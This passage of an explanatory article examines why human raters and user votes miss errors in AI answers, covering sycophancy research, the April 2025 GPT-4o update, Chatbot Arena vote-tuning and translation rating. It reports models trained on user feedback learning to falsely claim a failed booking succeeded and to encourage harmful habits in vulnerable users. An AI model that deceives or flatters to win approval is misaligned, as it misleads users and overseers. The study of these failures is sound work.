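| **Complex language** | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every output the crowdworkers marked was wrong, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty outputs written without a style instruction (4.3 out of 20.3). On the same assumption, they caught about 9% of the faulty assertive outputs and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. They marked half as many assertive outputs as those written without a style instruction, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the assertive ones.

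The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match counts of 12 faulty outputs in 59 with no instruction, 14 in 57 with the assertive instruction and 6 in 48 with the cautious one. Chance could explain the difference between the first two, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

These crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid £0.60 per pair of outputs, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each output, so they can't have searched for much.

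The raters were not obviously careless. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. An attention check like this identifies people who aren't reading, but those who pass it can still miss most false statements. Raters also erred in the other direction by marking more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though these were just as true as before. It was as if a bad first impression had affected their other judgments.

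Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores. Better answers may simply sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't establish that people reward a confident tone. The hidden instructions provide some causal evidence that they do. Instructions to write assertively raised the scores slightly, and instructions to write cautiously produced the lowest scores.

All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but the human tendency seems to have persisted. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that wording that expresses uncertainty can help them judge it better.

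### Answers that a layperson cannot verify

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how well people check answers to questions of varying difficulty. They asked one set of participants how likely people were to fail at each question, and used the replies to place the questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, participants saw models' answers and labelled each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The participants were mostly non-experts, recruited through Prolific and paid £9 an hour.

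The researchers looked for a safe range of difficulty in each task, where the model was seldom wrong and people seldom accepted its errors.

| Task | Example | Safe range? |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 24427 + 7120 | Only for easy sums |
| **Anagrams** | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | Yes, over a wider range |
| **Geography** | The largest city less than 98 km from Altea | None |
| **Science** | The missing reagents in a chemical reaction | None |
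| **Transforming information** | Cut 15 minutes from each keynote in an agenda and move everything else up | None |

The anagram may take a while to solve, but anyone who sees the answer "quoting" can check it letter by letter. A rater who doesn't know the Spanish coast can't check the name of a city just by reading it. In the agenda task, the rater has everything needed to check the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain the errors raters miss there. A lack of time, effort or care is the more likely cause.

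Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that participants typically judged between 10% and 40% of wrong answers to be correct. Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as how often people believe a wrong answer is correct, excluding avoided questions. That could also mean a share of all the answers given, in which case the false positive rate, which counts only wrong answers, would be higher than 10–40%.

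Participants could tell which questions were hard, and the models made more errors on those questions. But participants didn't reject answers to hard questions any more often, so they made too little use of difficulty as a sign that an answer might be wrong.

The study does not isolate the effect of human feedback on these oversights. Zhou and colleagues compared the models' own errors across nine pairs, each with one model that had been tuned further and one that hadn't. The tuned models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. But six of the pairs come from the BLOOM family, whose tuned versions learned from a mixture of tasks, not from human ratings. The results of the checking study are also broken down by task and difficulty, not by pair, so they can't show whether tuning made wrong answers harder to recognise or whether larger models simply write more plausible ones.

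The models tested all date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models will make different errors, but verifying a chemical reaction is no easier for a layperson.

### Persuasive agreement with a mistake

Some wrong answers repeat what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions, such as that all rocks are solid or that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote a sycophantic answer arguing for the misconception and a correction explaining why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons.

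The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder. The paper shows their choices in a chart and says only that they picked the sycophantic answer a "non-negligible fraction of the time". It gives more precise figures for the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) that helped to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, this model scored the sycophantic answer above the correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction was only a short remark such as "I don't think that's right", the model scored the sycophantic answer higher in 95% of all cases. The 95% figure is weak evidence about how the model treats truth, since such a remark is hardly a useful reply.

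The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They told a model to deceive people and had it write 4,096 versions of each sycophantic answer, then used the one a preference model rated most appealing. The paper doesn't describe a similar selection for the corrections. The study therefore shows how people fare against highly optimised persuasion, not a typical chatbot.

It also tests something narrower than flattery. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the mistaken belief, so agreement did not flatter them. They were judging two arguments about a fact, and the researchers had forbidden them to consult any source. Missing knowledge, missing information and persuasive style all worked against them at once. (The difficulty levels are rough too, because they measure how likely Claude 2 thought each misconception was to be true, and a few of the misconceptions may not even be false.)

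Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs or preferences was one of the best predictors of that choice. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

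Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured both how strongly an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded answers from three datasets, including Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In a test on 299 examples, the model's judgment matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

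| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred answer agreed more** | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| **Both agreed equally** | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| **Preferred answer agreed less** | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap (more minus less), all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| **Gap, valid factual claims** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

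Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters' preference for agreement is stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The reverse is true in Chatbot Arena.

Even the lower numbers give little reason to trust the raters as a safeguard. If people reliably recognised an invalid claim and penalised answers that endorsed it, the last row would be far below zero, but its lowest figure is −2.3. The numbers are also only correlations, because two answers to the same prompt differ in many ways besides how much they agree.

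### How much time and effort do raters spend?

An experiment could isolate the effect of time by randomly assigning different time limits to raters who judge the same outputs. A similar experiment could vary access to sources. Such experiments are hard to find. Wen and colleagues kept the time limit fixed, Hosking and colleagues let everyone who marked errors search the web, and Sharma and colleagues didn't let anyone search. Comparing these studies doesn't show the effect of time or sources, since their tasks and outputs also differ.

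The closest evidence comes from studies that record how long people take. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Choosing between two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring an output against a list of criteria took 4.73 minutes. Choosing between two outputs was also the more accurate way to identify the better ones, and annotators picked the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time. But the two methods involve different kinds of work, so the result doesn't show how a tighter time limit would affect either one.

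Many raters don't use the time they have. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had to label texts and briefly explain each label. They had up to six minutes but took two minutes and 20 seconds on average, so a longer limit would have changed little. The researchers read every submission and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the explanation was empty or copied. Accepted submissions took three minutes on average, which implies roughly one minute and 40 seconds for the rejected ones.

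Ordinary raters miss more errors in long texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened its crowdworkers, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. The paper concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long inputs when the judgment may be subjective.

Even raters who read the responses may read them unevenly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing one. They often stopped before the end of the response they rejected and were more likely to reread the one they chose. The researchers suggest that people prefer to confirm the quality of their favourite. If so, they may never read a correct warning at the end of the other response.

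### Choices that people do not hold on to

A rater's verdict may not reflect a settled judgment. In one psychology experiment, researchers asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After 10 of those choices, Wu showed them an answer on a new page, labeled it as their choice, and asked why they had chosen it. In four of the 10 cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

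In 42 cases, the participant explained their choice by praising something found only in the swapped-in answer. One had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer's name became linked to the planet Venus, then saw an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet and praised its "specific and accurate information". In 69 cases, the reason fitted the original choice, so the participant seems to have remembered that choice and either missed the swap or not bothered to object. The other 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

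The 91% doesn't measure wrong labels, because participants made their choice before the swap and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded it correctly. Participants also saw only one answer when explaining their choice, while professional tools often display both. The experiment shows that many raters aren't firmly committed to their choices and will justify the opposite one, but it doesn't show that their first choice was mistaken.

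Asking raters the same question twice tests their consistency more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time. Raters who chose one answer with 80% probability and the other with 20% would match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). There were only 75 comparisons, and "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers later tested models only on "much better" ones.

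Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases in existing data. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange very different scores, and judged that 25 offered no basis for a real preference. They picked these cases because the scores differed, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. In a second dataset, which gives a better idea, people rated the harmfulness of pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

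People's judgments are more stable on some tasks than on others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators how similar two responses were, and they rated the same pair very consistently after a long delay. Different annotators also agreed more about similarity of form than similarity of meaning, which fits the general pattern that surface features are easier to judge.

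### Which of these errors can more raters repair?

Adding raters works well against random mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater as either judging carefully or flipping a coin. Suppose 40% of verdicts are coin flips and a careful rater is right 80% of the time. A single verdict is then right 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and a majority of eleven independent verdicts is right about 90% of the time.

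Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the same vote reduces accuracy when a persuasive error fools most careful raters. If careful raters pick the correct answer only 30% of the time, the majority of a panel of eleven that also includes careless raters is right only 20% of the time. Dismissing the careless raters would lower this to 8%, because their random guesses pull the vote towards 50%.

Large panels can therefore give very stable results without being right. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about how chatbots should place advertisements in their answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the halves gave almost the same results, with a reliability of 0.966 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect. That may be all a developer needs to know about advertising preferences, but on a factual question, two halves of a panel that share a blind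 spot would agree just as closely on a wrong answer.

Inconsistent raters' errors don't always cancel out either. In the harmfulness data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Averaging everyone's scores therefore makes prompts look less harmful than the consistent raters judged them to be.

Wu found a similar difference when training reward models, which also pool many people's choices. Reversing a random 30% of the training labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, but reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons left the model almost unable to separate good answers from bad.

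The table sorts the findings by their most likely cause, although only the research on style varied its cause directly.

| Why raters miss the error | Clearest evidence | What a majority vote can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of time or effort** | Half of the submissions on Mechanical Turk rejected; errors accepted in the agenda-type tasks | Repairs random slips. Fails if most raters skip the same check. |
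| **Lack of knowledge** | Non-experts accepting wrong answers in science and geography | Helps only if most raters know the answer. Otherwise they outvote the few who do. |
| **Missing information** | Crowdworkers forbidden to check facts about misconceptions | Nothing, if no rater can see the evidence. |
| **Response to style** | Fewer errors marked in assertive outputs | Little, because most raters respond the same way. |

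The share of errors caught also depends on how researchers combine the verdicts. Hosking and colleagues collected about four verdicts per output and used the most common one. If each rater had a 30% chance of spotting a given error, independently of the others, this rule would catch 22% of errors, counting a tie as half. Flagging an output whenever any of the four raters objected would catch 76%, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each rater wrongly objected to 5% of sound outputs, this second rule would flag about 19% of them, and someone with the time and knowledge to settle the matter would have to check every flagged output.

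## What happens when users' approval both shapes and judges a chatbot?

ChatGPT users can rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some websites ask visitors to vote for the better of two answers. Developers get these ratings for free, so some train models on them and also use them to decide whether a new model is an improvement.

### How users differ from paid raters

A user who rates an answer has usually written the question too. This helps in judging whether the answer is what the user wanted, since, as *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out, only the user knows the intent behind a prompt. It helps less in judging facts, because people often ask about things they don't know. They may also already hold a view and hope to hear it confirmed. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers judged answers that agreed with a stranger's misconception,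 whereas a user may be judging an answer that agrees with their own.

Developers rarely check users' ratings. Wen and colleagues gave their raters practice items and dismissed careless raters, but nobody screens the users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such a rating also gives less information than a comparison, because the user sees only one answer and may not realise that a better one was possible.

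Users' votes do contain information. When three experts judged 100 of the exchanges that Miroyan and colleagues collected, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The model may also know a good deal about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share on average. Users reveal things about themselves as they talk, so a model can learn to treat different people differently. Anthropic's crowdworkers were closer to users in this respect because they chatted with the model they were rating.

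### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

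OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used.

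Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was off. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

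The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product. The update had just added the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. If users press thumbs-up when a model flatters them, their ratings reward flattery during training and then count in the model's favour during the test.

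OpenAI blames user feedback for only part of the problem. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". Memory sometimes made the effect worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that look harmless individually can together make training favour flattery, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the combined reward for a candid reply is 0.4 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.15. The candid reply still earns more after one or two changes, but after all three the flattering reply is ahead by 0.05, and training begins to favour it. OpenAI published no such figures and no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that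 signal contributed.

Users also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and its first account thanks the people who spoke up. A person may enjoy one flattering reply but grow uneasy after a week of them, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only the first reaction. This fits OpenAI's remark that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

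OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery that people tire of, but it won't help when a user never finds out that an answer was false.

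### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues had studied this kind of training a few months earlier, using language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of the first kind and fewer of the second, and used the updated model in the next round.

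In one of the four settings, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. Over the training rounds, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This case is much like the failed software installation that Lang and colleagues analysed, where the rater sees only a log.

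Another setting imitates a conversation with a therapist. The researchers made most of the simulated users sensible, and only a few rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when these few made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This would barely show in an average approval rate. If approval among that 2% rose from 20% to 90% and nobody else's changed, the overall rate would rise by 1.4 points, which looks like a small improvement. Breaking the figures down by type of user wouldn't help either, because the people the model harmed would look the most satisfied.

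Standard tests missed much of the change too. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and in the version with 2% vulnerable users they didn't differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success and didn't stop it from talking users out of their trips.

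The simulation shows what models can learn from exploitable feedback, but it can't show how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users exploitable. They also call one of their settings unrealistic. And they trained on user reactions alone or with the safeguards just described, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other rewards.

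The simulation study cites the experiment by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. That evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2024, because a later re-examination found the missing text in the experiment. Micah Carroll, who shared first authorship of the simulation study, co-wrote the re-examination.

### Chatbot Arena as a test and a source of training data

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, compare two models without knowing which they are, then vote for one or declare a tie. The site's operators, now called Arena, use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Reward models use the same σ formula, but here it gives each chatbot a single score, β, instead of scoring each answer.

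The published scores look like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead means about 52%.

Developers can also train models on data from the site. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on its votes. According to Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's operators share conversation data with developers who test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%. If a developer trains a model on this data and then enters it in the ranking, the model is judged by the same pool of users who helped shape it.

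### What wins votes

The search version of the site is a good test, because its chatbots cite web pages and a reader can check whether a page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues gathered more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in 2025. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim it was cited for. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry formula.

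Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal and one is a unit higher on the study's normalised scale for either kind of citation, voters should choose it about 57% of the time. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes. Voters usually have to open the page to tell whether a citation is relevant, and these figures suggest that few do so or act on what they find.

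Voters also preferred longer answers, though this preference was less than half as strong when they had asked for a simple fact. All these figures are correlations. Voters may have liked answers with many citations because those answers were also more thorough.

Tone also affects which answers users prefer. In a 2025 analysis, Arena had a language model classify the tone of each chatbot's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

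The data-labelling company Surge AI checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a far higher rate than the experts in the search study. It has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells judgments that compete with free votes.

### Models tuned for the vote

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meta's launch announcement cited this version's score of 1417 as evidence of Maverick's quality. The Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

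The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena's ranking had reached second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but the version released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entered version's contests, and The Decoder found that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. AiNews reports that the public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said that it experiments with many variants, and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised ones, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

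The episode shows that a developer can gain many places in the ranking by adapting a model to these voters. Finding out whether the adapted model also made more mistakes would require checking both versions' answers against an answer key.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates a developer's result for two separate reasons.

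One reason the top-scoring variant of a chatbot does well is luck. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. This advantage disappears as new votes come in. The other reason is that voters like some variants more than others. Choosing the favourite is then best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers, and the favourite will keep its lead when similar people cast new votes.

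The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported around 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and around 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as votes accumulate. It added that any lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But Arena is treating "better" as the same as "more popular with voters". If voters favour answers with irrelevant citations, a variant that adds more of them can keep its lead however many new votes arrive.

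Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on the site's data. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared it with Llama-3.1-8B on 500 hard prompts from the site. They also evaluated it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on the site's prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 23.5% | 66.5% |
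| **30%** | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| **70%** | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, stayed flat or fell slightly. This resembles rising approval without rising correctness, but a language model judged these contests, and Arena objects that the result therefore isn't reliable evidence about human votes. The model being tested may also have gained from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word the next month. MMLU also doesn't test the winning answers themselves, so it can't show whether they were right.

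### How the operators adjust for style

The operators had begun to correct for style before these disputes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term to the ranking formula:

P(voters prefer A to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z describes how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how much voters care about those differences. For length, z starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different, and answers of 500 and 520 as nearly the same. The method does the same for headings, bold text and lists. It estimates β and γ together from the votes, so a chatbot no longer gets credit for wins that the length of its answers can explain.

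Length mattered most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. A later version that also accounted for emojis and tone moved the experimental Llama 4 entry down.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overcorrect. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the formula could then attribute some of the real improvement to length. The method can also undercorrect, because it removes only the effects of features that somebody measured. If a false statement wins votes because it sounds plausible, those votes still raise β.

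Arena's operators have since changed several rules. In September 2025, according to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they added a filter that removes votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. That month, they also began marking a model's score as preliminary if its votes came from anonymous testing. The label stays until the model receives enough new votes after its release. As of April 2026, developers may still test several variants privately, but a model that enters the ranking shortly before its public release must be identical to the released version.

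For the search ranking, by contrast, the operators left out the style correction by default in August 2025, because style seemed to affect search votes differently and they wanted to study it first. Citations appeal to voters in that ranking, so the unadjusted scores include any advantage from irrelevant citations.

In 2026 the site also began to rely on more than votes. In June it added a ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The ranking uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. In October the operators added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. File downloads still depend on what users notice, but a count of false claims can include ones that users miss if whoever does the counting checks what the agent did. Arena also now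 runs a service, based on more than five million votes, that chooses which model should answer a request.

### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

Users may like a friendly tone for its own sake, which would be harmless if tone didn't affect content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten pairs.

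The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the gap between the warm and the original models grew to 11 points. It also widened when users said they were sad.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound cold and direct. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so warmth itself seems to have caused the warm models' extra errors.

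The study trained its models to imitate rewritten replies, with no rater or reward, so it did not test training on approval. It therefore supports only the last step of the argument that users reward warmth, that training on their approval makes the model warmer, and that the warmth brings errors. A reward that also penalised mistakes might produce a model that is both warm and accurate.

A routine check could easily miss these errors. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and a test of school mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The larger losses appeared when questions included the user's feelings or mistaken beliefs, which people often mention in real conversations but standard test questions leave out.

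## What changes when experts judge the answers?

When Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of outputs themselves, they found far more factual errors than their crowdworkers had. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about an update that users liked. Neither case shows how much expertise contributed, because the experts probably also took more care or had a different task. Researchers in machine translation have come closer to measuring this by having professionals and non-experts judge the same translations under similar conditions.

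### Did machine translation match human translators?

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no significant difference between the quality scores human raters give to a system's translations and to human translations. The raters were bilingual crowdworkers, who scored single sentences from 0 to 100 in random order. A system can meet this definition because it translates well or because the raters miss its errors.

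Microsoft released its data, so other teams could have the same translations judged again. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk hired professional translators and asked them which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On single sentences, they chose the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they chose the machine translation 74 times and the human one 104 times.

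One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Even a skilled translator who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object. All the raters in this comparison were professionals, and the difference in their judgments came from the extra text.

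Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested the effect of raters' expertise instead. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the same translations, and all five could see the surrounding Chinese sentences. The team converted the rankings to scores with TrueSkill, a method similar to chess ratings. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's among the professionals and 0.38 points higher among the researchers. Only the difference among the professionals was statistically significant.

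Five people are a small sample, and the two groups differed in more than training. One of the professionals was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so better knowledge of English may explain some of the gap.

Toral and colleagues also found that half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and on this half Microsoft's system scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the human translators. Better raters would not have fixed this flaw, because it came from the choice of texts.

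Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, report that the human translations contained significantly fewer errors, so the professionals who preferred them were responding to at least some real differences. Professional habit could also have contributed to their preference.

### Crowdworkers and professionals on the same scale

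The largest comparison is *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). It covers two language pairs, with ten sets of translations for each. Most sets came from leading systems in a 2020 competition, and two or three per pair were human translations. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, and both groups could scroll through the whole document.

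| Translation | Crowd score (rank) | Professional score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Human B | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| Human A | 5.20 (2nd) | 4.90 (2nd) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| Tohoku, the professionals' top machine | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
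| VolcTrans, the professionals' top machine | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP, the crowd's top choice | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The rise of the human translations matters more than THUNLP's fall from first to seventh, because the professionals gave the leading machines such close scores that their exact order means little.

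Linguists created the "human paraphrase" by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers marked it down because they prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. If so, training on their ratings would favour literal translations too.

Each passage received three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd, which could account for some changes in rank. But professionals scored the best German machine translation 1.16 points lower than the crowd did, and the best human translation only 0.15 points lower. Neither the extra ratings nor uniformly harsher scoring can explain that difference.

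A separate group of six professionals then marked individual errors, giving 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. From English to German, the best machine translation averaged 2.02 points per passage and the best human translation 0.75. The ranking by penalty points correlated weakly with the competition's official ranking for translations into German, and negatively for translations from Chinese into English. The official raters of the English translations had compared each one with a reference translation without seeing the Chinese source, which probably contributed to the negative correlation.

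Earlier studies had concluded that crowdworkers' ratings were very similar to experts'. Läubli and colleagues point out that the "experts" in those studies were computational linguists who build translation systems, and may not have been good translators themselves. The older systems also wrote less fluently, which made their errors easier to spot. The systems from 2018 and 2020 are now out of date too, but errors still become harder to spot whenever a model's fluency improves faster than its accuracy.

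### Physicians and lay readers on the same medical answers

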